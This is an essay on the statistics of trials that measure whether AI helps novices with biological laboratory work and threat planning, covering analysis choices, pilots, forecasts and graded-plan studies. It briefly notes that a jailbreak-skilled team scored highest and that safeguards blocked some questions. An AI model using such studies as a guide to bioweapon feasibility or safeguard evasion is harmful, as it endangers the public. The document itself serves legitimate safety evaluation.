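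Drug regulators ask researchers to define the *estimand* before they choose a method of analysis. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US edition of an international guideline, defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial sets out to estimate. The description covers the participants, the treatments being compared and the outcome. It must also deal with *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. The framework isn't always easy to apply. In *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025) listed topics that still needed clarification six years after regulators finalised it.

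The primary estimand for Hong and colleagues was the difference between the arms in the share of people who completed all three core tasks, regardless of what participants did after random assignment. This measures the effect of *offering* AI, so the 77 people in the AI arm include two who withdrew within 48 hours without ever using the models. For time to success, the researchers estimated what would have happened if nobody had left. The two results for cell culture therefore estimate slightly different effects.

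The *full analysis set* contained all 153 participants. The *per-protocol set* contained the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished all five tasks early. Without the exception for early finishers, the fastest participants could have been excluded because they had no reason to keep attending. A three-person committee that did not know who had used AI decided who qualified.

International guidance strongly recommends the full analysis set for trials designed to show that one treatment is better than another. But according to the FDA document, the effect among everyone assigned to a treatment may not always be the most useful one for decisions. That concern seems fair for misuse, because a determined attacker probably wouldn't skip sessions. The effect among people who persist may therefore be closer to what policymakers worry about.

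Estimating that effect from the per-protocol set is risky, though. If bad advice from chatbots drove weaker participants out of the AI arm while similar people stayed in the other arm, the remaining AI users would do better on average even if AI gave them no help. Different kinds of people could have left each arm even though the trial excluded almost equal numbers from both.

The choice of analysis set barely changed the risk ratio for the primary endpoint, which was 0.80 in the per-protocol set and 0.79 in the full set. But the upper limit for the risk difference rose from 6.9 to 8.2 percentage points, so a developer who wanted to rule out a seven-point gain could do so with one set but not the other.

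### Changes made along the way

Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted, a public registry, before participants began any activities. They also registered the times of the public random numbers they would use to assign participants to arms, so nobody could repeat the draw until the arms looked favourable. They registered the detailed statistical analysis plan separately, after the trial had started but before *unblinding*, when the analysts learned who had been in which arm.

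Several things changed between the registration and the paper:

| Change | When | What the researchers could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Lower DNA yield required for the cloning milestone | Before anyone submitted a sample | No results for that task |
| Easier entry standard added for pipetting | Day 2 | Early pass rates, but not by arm |
| Fisher's exact test replaced the z-test | In the analysis plan, before unblinding | Few successes overall, but not by arm |
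| Pass mark for virus production cut from 1 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹⁰ copies per millilitre | After the last session, before unblinding | All the results, but not by arm |
| Bayesian model combining the tasks added | After the results | Results by arm |

The researchers cut the virus-production pass mark fivefold after the work was over. They explained that they had given participants only small amounts of DNA, and they set the new mark to match what their own staff could achieve. The timing makes this change look the most suspicious, but it did not affect the false-positive rate, because if AI had no effect, the extra passes were equally likely to come from either arm. Researchers who knew which arm each participant was in could have tried several pass marks and kept the one with the widest gap between arms, which is the same as picking the best of several endpoints.

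Lowering the pass mark for virus production changed what the trial measured. Virus production is a core task, so the primary endpoint also became easier, though only 23 of 153 people met the lower mark.

The pipetting change affected the trial's conditions more than its main outcome. The internet-only arm was slower at pipetting, so it may have gained slightly more from the easier standard, which would narrow any later difference between the arms.

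The registered z-test relies on a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when there are few successes. Researchers could see that the total was small without knowing how the successes were split between the groups, and Fisher's test treats that total as fixed, so switching to it was safe. The switch made no practical difference to the primary endpoint, where Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.759 and the z-test would have given about 0.64.

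The switch to Fisher's test mattered more for cell culture. The ordinary z-test gives a p-value of about 0.042 for that task, which is significant, while Fisher's test gives 0.059. The reason for the switch hardly applies there, because 95 people succeeded. If the researchers had switched after unblinding, critics could have accused them of hiding a positive result, but the date of the plan is good evidence that they switched earlier.

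All of this holds only if the blinding worked. The two arms used separate rooms, so staff might have found out who had AI. But participants used a pseudonym for daily activities and a secret code for their samples, so staff who recognised someone in the laboratory could not tell from that how the person's samples had scored.

### Testing in one direction only

Hong and colleagues registered a one-sided test because they hypothesized that AI would help. With the same planning values and 90% power, a two-sided test at the 5% level would have needed about 23% more people, or roughly 92 per arm instead of 75.

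A one-sided test for benefit can't detect harm. In cloning, 12 people succeeded in the AI arm and 14 in the other, with a p-value of 0.752. If nobody in the AI arm had succeeded, the p-value would have been 1, which also counts as "not significant". In that case, a two-sided test would have given a p-value below 0.0001, clear evidence that AI made people worse at the task.

Whether AI has no effect or hinders its users may not matter much for a decision about releasing a model. It matters more for predicting the next model's effect, because a model that hinders users with bad advice could be followed by one that avoids those mistakes and helps them.

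The paper's two-sided confidence intervals partly make up for this. The interval for cloning includes both substantial harm and substantial benefit. However, a one-sided test at 5% corresponds to a 90% interval, so a result can be significant while the 95% interval includes no effect. Drug trials usually avoid this mismatch by setting one-sided tests at 2.5%.

### Did AI help with cell culture?

In the full set, one more success in the AI arm would have lowered the p-value for cell culture from 0.059 to about 0.04. In the per-protocol set, 51 of 64 people succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it (P = 0.025).

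In both the full and per-protocol sets, 11 more people succeeded with AI than without it. The per-protocol result is significant because that set leaves out 21 people who failed, 11 with AI and ten without, and two who succeeded in each arm. If those people left for reasons unrelated to AI, excluding them removes some noise. But we can't tell from the trial whether they did, so the full set is safer to rely on.

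Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes. A *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% no matter how the tests are related. With four tests, the threshold is 0.0125, and both 0.059 and 0.025 are above it.

Hong and colleagues chose not to adjust for multiple comparisons, arguing that each outcome reflects a distinct laboratory skill and that an adjustment would be overly conservative. The second argument has some merit. With a threshold of 0.0125, a study needs about 54% more people to keep 80% power, and Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the same people tend to succeed at several tasks, as they did in this study.

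Their argument works if readers treat each task as a separate question and give equal attention to all four answers. Someone who only wanted to know about cell culture, for example, has no reason to care how many other tasks there were. But most readers want to know whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory, and they will notice the task with the biggest difference. The paper encourages this by stating in its discussion that AI access "did improve cell culture performance". That is too confident for a result that missed significance in the main analysis and would have missed it by more after a correction for multiple comparisons.

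### Plans that might have found more

Researchers can test several endpoints without dividing the 5% significance level among them. They list the endpoints in a fixed order and test each at the full 5%, but stop at the first one that isn't significant. The chance of any false positive is still at most 5%, because they only test past the first endpoint where AI has no effect if that endpoint gives a false positive.

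A study has a better chance of establishing *some* effect if it tests an endpoint with many successes before moving on to the harder question. If the all-steps endpoint comes first, one unlucky result ends the testing, as would have happened in this trial. The table shows how cell culture would have fared under different plans.

| Plan | Threshold for cell culture | Full set (P = 0.059) | Per-protocol set (P = 0.025) |
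|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, as in the trial | 0.05 | Not significant | Significant |
| Bonferroni correction for four tasks | 0.0125 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Fixed order, all-steps endpoint first | n/a | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fixed order, cell culture first | 0.05 | Not significant | Significant |

The researchers could also have made a finer measure the primary endpoint, such as the furthest step each person reached, but they would have needed to define every step before the trial, which is difficult. In the AI arm, 56 people counted as having requested the correct materials for cloning. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested several DNA fragments that included the right ones. Only 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt. Both definitions are reasonable, and the second is probably more informative,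 but it reduces the number who pass the step by more than 40%. A researcher who chose between them after unblinding could shift the result without intending to.

Researchers would have to specify a pooled model in even more detail in advance, including its priors and the probability of benefit that would count as a positive finding. They would also have to simulate how often the model would reach that probability if AI had no effect, because a 95% threshold does not automatically give a 5% false-positive rate.

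It's not clear that either measure would have made this trial conclusive. The pooled model's probabilities, 78% for the core sequence and 85.5% for a "typical" task, would have missed a 95% threshold. The highest of the four probabilities from the ordered steps, 96.4%, would have passed, but a Bonferroni correction for four tasks would raise the threshold to 98.75%. A more sensitive primary measure would have given the trial a better chance at the outset, but these data would still have been ambiguous under most plans.

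METR also recommends pre-registering predictions, and found them a useful reference point for this trial. A dated forecast makes it harder for people to claim later that they expected the result. It doesn't make the forecast more accurate. In this trial, the baseline rate assumed in planning was nearly three times the observed rate.

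## How pilots and forecasts set the expected success rate

A trial's sample size depends on guesses about the success rate in each arm. For example, 62 people per arm give 80% power to detect a rise from 20% to 40%. If the true rates are 7% and 14%, the same trial has only about 36% power, even though AI still doubles the chance of success.

Researchers can base the expected success rate on a pilot, in which a few people attempt the task, or on forecasts of what a trial will find. Several organisations have run small laboratory pilots and one has run a sizeable forecasting survey, but trials designed around their numbers would have differed greatly.

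### The Los Alamos pilot

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Los Alamos researchers randomly assigned ten employees with no biology laboratory experience to two arms of five. The AI arm used OpenAI's o1 model in addition to the internet. Participants had to get bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The work took about three days, and those who failed could try once more. The researchers then tested the finished samples for proinsulin.

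| Definition of success | Internet only | AI | One-sided p-value (Fisher) | People per arm to detect a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three days passed at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 | 16 |
| All three days passed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 | 62 |
| Proinsulin found in the sample | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | 74 |

(The paper's text mentions only one extra success at the second attempt in the internet-only arm, but its total and its results table both imply two.)

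The baseline rate in this one pilot was 20%, 60% or 40%, depending on the definition of success. The last column gives the sample size needed for 80% power if the observed rates were the true ones, and it varies more than fourfold. Planning from the gap in a pilot is also risky because researchers are more likely to run a large trial when the pilot looks promising, and a pilot is more likely to look promising if luck has exaggerated the effect.

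An expert helped participants who got stuck, for example by assisting with a prompt, and gave brief guidance before second attempts. The 60% baseline therefore describes people who had the internet and some expert help, and a novice working alone would probably do worse. The paper warns against treating the control group's success as a ground truth.

The Los Alamos team describes the results as "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring" but acknowledges that the study was too small for statistical significance. The results are also consistent with no uplift. With five people per arm, a difference is significant under Fisher's test only if the arms differ by at least four successes, such as five against one.

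The team also thought the task was too easy to be useful, because most participants completed it without AI. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete with the internet alone, and suggest making tasks harder with time limits, incomplete reagents or mislabelled samples. However, with a task that hard, a small trial would have little chance of detecting an effect if AI only doubled the success rate. Mislabelling samples could also make the task less like the one an attacker would face, which would conflict with the team's advice to choose representative tasks.

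### The pilots by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 with eight people, some with access to a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the pilot found no evidence of uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well on the fairly basic tasks. When most people succeed without AI, AI can raise the success rate only a little.

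Anthropic took the pilot result as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people had suggested. The later cell culture results fit that view, but predictions for cloning or virus production based on the pilot would have been far too optimistic. Even if all eight people had passed everything, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate would have had a lower bound of 68%. If three independent tasks each had that success rate, a participant would have only a 31% chance of completing all three.

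The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions internal studies in which novices with an LLM could succeed at "hard wet lab tasks", meaning hands-on laboratory work. People who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, but people who get further also have more to ask about. The report doesn't give the studies' participant numbers or success rates, so other researchers can't use them to plan a trial.

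### What a small pilot can tell researchers

The pilots in the table below all have a baseline rate of 20% and differ only in size. The last two columns give the number of people per arm that a trial would need for 80% power to detect a doubling, if the true rate were at either end of the pilot's interval. If the true rate were 20%, the trial would need 62 people per arm, regardless of the pilot's size.

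| Pilot result | 95% Wilson interval | People per arm at the lower end | People per arm at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3.6% to 62.4% | 481 | Doubling impossible |
| 2 of 10 | 5.7% to 51.0% | 296 | Doubling impossible |
| 8 of 40 | 10.5% to 34.8% | 146 | 22 |
| 20 of 100 | 13.3% to 28.9% | 108 | 33 |

After a pilot with five or ten people, researchers can't tell whether they need a few dozen participants or several hundred. If the true baseline is above 50%, the success rate can't double. Even a pilot with 100 people in the internet-only arm, more than that arm had in the trial by Hong and colleagues, would leave the required sample size uncertain by a factor of about three.

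When success is rare, a small pilot often has no successes. If the true rate is 6.6%, a pilot of five people will have none about 71% of the time, and a pilot of ten about half the time. With no successes out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%, which includes nearly every rate a planner would have considered without the pilot.

Hong and colleagues assumed a baseline success rate of 18.8% for completing all steps. To show that this rate was too high, a pilot would have needed about 45 people in the internet-only arm alone, working for the full eight weeks. With three successes among 45 people, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 17.9%, just below the assumed rate. The pilot arm would have been more than half the size of the same arm in the real trial.

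Piloting each step separately is cheaper, but errors in the step rates multiply. For the three core tasks, the product of the planned rates was eleven times the product of the observed rates. The planned all-steps rate was only 2.9 times too high because the overlap between tasks was stronger than expected, which partly cancelled this error. Researchers can't count on that happening again.

Hong and colleagues write that the tasks were considerably harder than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested, and they recommend larger pilots or longer trials. They also write that success at cell culture was much higher than anticipated. Their planning value for that task was almost exactly right, so they may be referring to what people in the field generally expected.

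### What forecasters expected

Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, during the trial's last month. The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. Their forecasts came too late to affect the sample size, but we can calculate the trial design they would have implied.

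| Median forecast | Internet only | AI | Power with 75 per arm | People per arm for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 76% | 115 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 45% | 278 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 36% | 385 |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* | n/a | n/a |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. The power figures use the bell-curve formula; using Fisher's exact test instead would lower each by roughly six to ten percentage points. Each group's two medians may come from different people, so a row may not match any one person's view.

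The virologists expected the most successes, but their forecasts imply the lowest power. They expected AI to add only ten percentage points, and a gain of that size is harder to detect from a baseline of 30% than from a lower one. The paper by Hong and colleagues mentions the overall forecast just before stating that the trial needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power. That sample size matches the team's planning values, but a trial planned around the forecast would have needed about 115 per arm.

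The forecasters' main mistake was to overestimate success in the AI arm. The 95% Wilson interval for the observed baseline is 2.8% to 14.5%, so the overall forecast of 12% could easily have been right about the underlying rate. But the interval for the AI arm is about 2% to 13%, and even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% is above that. The virologists' forecasts were too high for both arms.

Superforecasters came closest, but the survey is weak evidence that forecasting skill beats laboratory knowledge. It included only 17 virologists, and none of the institute's comparisons between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level. When the institute repeatedly resampled the respondents, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. Resampling addresses the small number of respondents, but they were all predicting the same trial, so a group that tends to give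 low forecasts would look skilled if the result happened to be low.

Forecasters often overestimate effects. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt, which reports that forecasters for 100 social science projects expected larger effects, on average, than researchers found. Suppose planners had believed the forecast of a rise from 12% to 27% and recruited 115 people per arm. If the true gain had been half as large, their power would have been about 47% instead of 90%, and they would have needed about three and a half times as many people to reach 90%.

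Forecasters overestimated AI's value to novices in the laboratory but underestimated its performance on a written troubleshooting test, so discounting every forecast of AI's effects could make some forecasts less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A planner who wants to correct for bias needs a record of forecasts about similar studies, and there is hardly any such record yet for laboratory uplift.

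### Averaging power over several guesses

Planners don't have to choose one pair of success rates and hope that it is right. They can calculate power for several plausible pairs, weight each by how likely they think it is, and take the average. Statisticians call this *assurance*. In symbols,

assurance = Σ wᵢ × power(p₁ᵢ, p₂ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight on scenario i, p₁ᵢ and p₂ᵢ are its success rates for the two arms, and the weights add up to one. With a continuous range of possible rates, an integral replaces the sum.

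Suppose planners gave equal weight to the trial's own planning values and to each of the three forecasts in the table. With 75 people per arm, power is about 91% under the planning values and 76%, 45% and 36% under the forecasts. Assurance, the average of these four chances of a significant result, would be 62%, well below the power under the planning values alone.

Every one of those scenarios assumes that AI helps. If the planners also gave a 20% chance to AI having no effect, assurance would fall to about 51%, since in that case a significant result would occur at most 5% of the time. A larger trial helps, but only up to a point:

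| People per arm | Assurance if AI certainly helps | Assurance with a 20% chance of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62% | 51% |
| 150 | 80% | 65% |
| 300 | 94% | 76% |

The last column cannot exceed 81%, however many people the researchers recruit. This limit is sensible because a trial of a useless AI should usually fail to find a benefit. Researchers who want to know how often the trial would detect a real effect can use the first assurance column, or calculate assurance separately for effects large enough to matter.

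The weights are subjective, but so is the choice to put all the weight on a single scenario, as a standard power calculation does. Assurance at least requires planners to state how unsure they are. They could use a pilot to adjust the weights, although a pilot with five people per arm should hardly change them.

### How large an effect would matter?

Power calculations often start from the effect that researchers expect, but for a safety decision it is better to start from the smallest effect that would change the decision, even if nobody expects it. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, and the answers provide a rough way to estimate that smallest effect. The outbreak had to cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and accidental releases counted.

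Respondents imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the internet-only arm succeeded, the median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% of participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%. These figures lie close to a straight line, with risk rising about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of success. The table uses that line to estimate the risks marked with a tilde, and assumes a baseline of 5% throughout.

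| Success rate in the AI arm | Outbreak risk in 2028 | Power with 75 per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | ~0.34% | 13% | 1,740 |
| 10% | ~0.4% | 32% | 340 |
| 15% | ~0.5% | 66% | 108 |
| 25% | 0.7% | 97% | 36 |

After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters gave a median forecast of 7% success for the AI arm in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. Both are well short of the fivefold increase that a trial of this size could easily detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would require more than 20 times as many people as the original trial. If the baseline stayed at 6.6%, detecting a rise to 7% would require about 49,000 people per arm, because the difference would be only 0.4 percentage points.

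The respondents agreed closely about 2026, with the middle half of their forecasts between 6% and 7.5%. They had all seen the same small trial and one another's earlier forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among independent forecasts would be. They also made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

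Smaller effects could matter too. On the straight line, doubling the success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. For an outbreak that meets the definition, that adds expected harm of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion a year. If detecting the doubling led to better safeguards, a trial with 340 people per arm would be well worth its cost, even at several times the $1.9 million spent on the first trial.

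This calculation relies heavily on the forecasts, which varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. Before the trial's results came out, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI arm to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. But when respondents were told to assume a 25% success rate in an imagined later trial, their median risk estimate was 0.7%. The imagined trial had newer models and a lower baseline, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

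A conditional forecast also measures more than the effect of AI on novices. A forecaster who learns that a new model helped a quarter of novices finish might reasonably conclude that it would help trained scientists even more, and raise their risk estimate for that reason. This doesn't matter much for an early warning, but it does if a developer wants to know how much risk blocking only novices would remove.

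How large an effect must be to matter also depends on other defences. In the institute's earlier survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA customers and orders, the forecast fell to 0.4%. The same uplift might therefore be tolerable in a country with screening but require urgent action in one without it.

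The Los Alamos team suggests starting from the attacker's persistence instead. As a rule of thumb, it recommends about 1/p people in the AI arm, where p is the attacker's chance of giving up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the arm needs about 100 people. However, if the true success rate were also 1%, an arm of 100 people would have only a 63% chance of containing at least one success, and a single success would not show that AI was responsible.

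The idea behind the rule is still useful, because persistence makes low success rates more dangerous. Suppose an attacker has a fixed chance s of succeeding at each attempt and a 1% chance of quitting after each failure. The chance of eventually succeeding is

s / [s + 0.01 × (1 − s)]

If the chance of success per attempt, s, is 0.5%, the attacker eventually succeeds about 33% of the time. If AI doubles s to 1%, that rises to about 50%. The exact figures are unreliable because real attackers would learn from their failures, and would also run out of money or materials or get caught. But a gain of half a percentage point per attempt could matter a great deal when an attacker keeps trying, and a trial would need about 3,700 people per arm to have 80% power to detect it.

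## Studies without a laboratory: graded plans and test questions

Researchers can avoid the problem of rare successes by leaving out laboratory work and asking participants either to write a plan, which experts grade, or to answer questions with known answers. This usually takes hours instead of weeks, and a participant whose plan would fail still gets a score that partly reflects how close it came to working.

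To compare two average scores, a study needs about this many people in each arm:

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores within an arm and δ is the gain in the average score. The formula contains no baseline rate, so if scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, about 50 people per arm give 80% power to detect a one-point gain with a one-sided test at the 5% level, whether the average score is 3 or 6.

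The drawback of graded plans and test questions is that nobody has to carry out the plan or use the answers. A one-point gain in score is also harder to interpret than one more participant completing the task, because it could come from tidier writing or from removing a fatal mistake.

### Twelve teams at RAND

Two studies published in early 2024 used graded plans. The models they tested are long out of date, so their results are mostly of historical interest, but later studies face the same design problems.

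Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three to play attackers and write an operational plan. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two LLMs, which the report calls A and B. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours.

Four biology experts and four security experts graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored again. The main outcome, viability, was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gives a geometric mean of 2.4, compared with an ordinary average of 2.9. Good logistics therefore can't fully make up for bad biology,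 which makes viability a mild version of an all-steps endpoint.

| Access | Teams | Average viability (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Either LLM | 8 | 3.30 |

Teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64). The published team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to 0.8 points. No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score on the scale.

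Although 36 people took part, each team produced one plan, so the comparison uses only 12 scores. With that much variation between teams, the study had 80% power only for a gain of about 1.4 points or more. A 1.4-point gain would have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 (significant flaws) to 4.9 (several modest flaws). The study is reasonable evidence against a larger gain but provides little evidence about a smaller one.

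The scores of three extra teams, all with LLM access, showed how much results depended on who was in the team. Two teams with little experience of biology or LLMs scored 2.12 and 1.25. A team skilled at jailbreaking scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. Its plan also skipped the group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. They recommend that future studies use more teams with more evenly matched skills. Both changes would help, because more teams would raise n and more even skills would lower σ in the formula above.

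The study also tested models with their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. The result therefore reflects the help those teams got from a 2023 chatbot with safeguards, which may be much less than the model could have provided without them. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had overstated its finding by concluding that LLMs don't increase the risk of an attack, when it had studied only the writing of plans.

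### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group got GPT-4 as well as the internet, so each arm had 25 people. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version.

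Each participant worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, in a single session of up to five hours. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included all the key steps) and for completeness (whether it included the necessary details). They didn't know which arm the answer came from.

| Average gain with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
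|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

The gain in completeness may partly reflect how chatbots write. OpenAI notes that models produce long answers full of detail, whereas people searching the internet don't always write down everything they find. Blind grading doesn't remove this problem, because graders still see the longer answers. Participants with AI in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also wrote about 38 more words per response.

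The accuracy scores had a different problem. If someone missed a preliminary step, the graders gave no points for more advanced steps in the same category. Walsh points out that a person who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. The rule makes sense because a real attempt would also stop at the early mistake, but it discards some of the partial information that makes graded plans attractive.

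OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for increased concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences weren't significant. In principle only a score of 10 meant success at a task, but a cut-off that demanding brings back the problem of rare successes. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except the one about generating ideas, so those cut-offs gave no useful information.

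OpenAI kept the sample small partly for safety reasons, because every run of the study exposes more people to information about biological threats. It acknowledges that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects.

### Did the correction hide a real effect?

OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if its researchers had tested only total accuracy. Instead, they ran a one-sided test for every combination of measure, task and group, with a Bonferroni correction. There were five measures, five tasks and two groups, which made 50 tests, so the significance threshold for each was 0.1%.

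Such a threshold greatly reduces power. With 25 people per arm, a single one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, the gain has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the test to have the same power.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that using the Bonferroni correction was a mistake. He wrote that it is meant for studies that search many comparisons for any significant result, and that this study had one obvious question, whether an LLM makes people more accurate. He recommended a larger follow-up with a single pre-registered test.

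He is right that fifty small tests are a poor way to answer the main question, and OpenAI writes that false negatives may be much worse than false positives when testing for danger. But choosing total accuracy after seeing the data can also bias the result. The uncorrected result is therefore suggestive evidence that GPT-4 helped experts write better answers, and a repeat with total accuracy as the primary endpoint could have settled the question cheaply.

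Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. One is that experts with GPT-4 were more likely than those without it to reach the cut-off on each of the five tasks, which would have a 1 in 32 chance if each task were an independent coin toss. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent.

He also points out that on one task, four of 25 experts reached the cut-off with GPT-4, compared with one of 25 without it, which he describes as a fourfold difference. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17, and an approximate interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.5 to 33. This comparison was also the most striking of several.

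### Better plans that still fail

Anthropic has run its own graded trials for several generations of models, and the early ones had very few participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that Anthropic's trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on acquiring bioweapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. But in a trial Anthropic described in March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

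Later trials used biologists with PhD-level training, and the gains were larger. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with the model, experts who had the model scored 1.97 times as high on planning a virus reconstruction as those with only the internet. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) covers trials with 33 biologists. The average score was 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference, but the graders again judged no plan fully viable.

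Average scores can rise even if none of the plans is workable, because a plan earns points for each correct element but a single serious error can make it useless. A hypothetical plan with 18 of 20 elements correct would score 0.90, but it would fail if either of the other two elements were essential. Graders can record such errors separately as *critical failures*.

A simple model shows how the two measures are related. Suppose critical failures occur independently, with an average of λ per plan. The chance that a plan has none is then

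P(no critical failures) = e^(−λ)

If AI reduces the average from six critical failures to four, the share of viable plans rises from 0.25% to 1.8%. That is about seven times as many, but in a trial with 16 people using the model, there would still be about a 74% chance of seeing no viable plan at all. (Real errors cluster in the plans of careless people, so the share of viable plans is probably higher than this formula suggests.)

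Finding no viable plans is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If 16 people use a model and all of their plans fail, the true share of viable plans could be as high as 17%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The number of critical failures per plan is more informative, because every plan contributes to it and a steady fall would be a warning before the first viable plan appears.

It also depends on graders recognising every fatal error on paper. They may miss some that would become obvious in the laboratory, or count an error as fatal when a competent person would notice and correct it within a day. The trial's confidence interval would not account for either mistake.

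### Comparing a small trial with a threshold

A developer has to decide how much uplift requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI used 8 out of 10 as its cut-off for a worrying answer, but conceded that turning such scores into a meaningful level of risk was difficult and that the field needed more research on thresholds.

A developer can also set the threshold as a ratio of average scores. If it decided to act when a model doubled the average, Anthropic's ratio of 1.97 for Opus 4.5 would fall just short, and a ratio of 1.73 (0.64 against 0.37) would fall a little further short.

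Small trials can't support such fine distinctions. If we assume, for illustration, that each arm had 16 people and scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for a ratio of 1.73 would run from about 1.3 to 2.3. That would leave almost no doubt that the model helped, but it wouldn't show whether the true ratio was above or below 2. If the true ratio were 1.73, a trial would need about 115 people per arm to have 80% power to show that it was below 2.

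A maximum score also limits the possible ratio. With a baseline of 0.37 and a maximum of 1, no model could raise the average by more than a factor of 2.7, so a fivefold threshold would never be reached, however dangerous the model was. A developer could make a higher ratio possible by recruiting weaker participants or writing a harder rubric, so the threshold is meaningful only for the participants and rubric it was designed for.

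A ratio of scores is also not the same as a ratio of risks. In the example with critical failures, a model that removed two of six errors made success seven times as likely, even though the average score might have risen by much less than half. Developers would do better to set thresholds for both the average score and the number of critical failures, and to compare each threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the estimate.

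### Test questions with known answers

Test questions avoid most disputes about grading. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared people with and without LLMs on eight sets of tasks. Six sets contained fixed questions, 206 in total, on subjects such as virology and molecular biology. Ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds, including graduates in English and film, answered these over two months. Another 47 people, who had STEM backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one per person. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours.

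The participants with AI could use several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. According to the paper, they were 4.16 times as accurate overall as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

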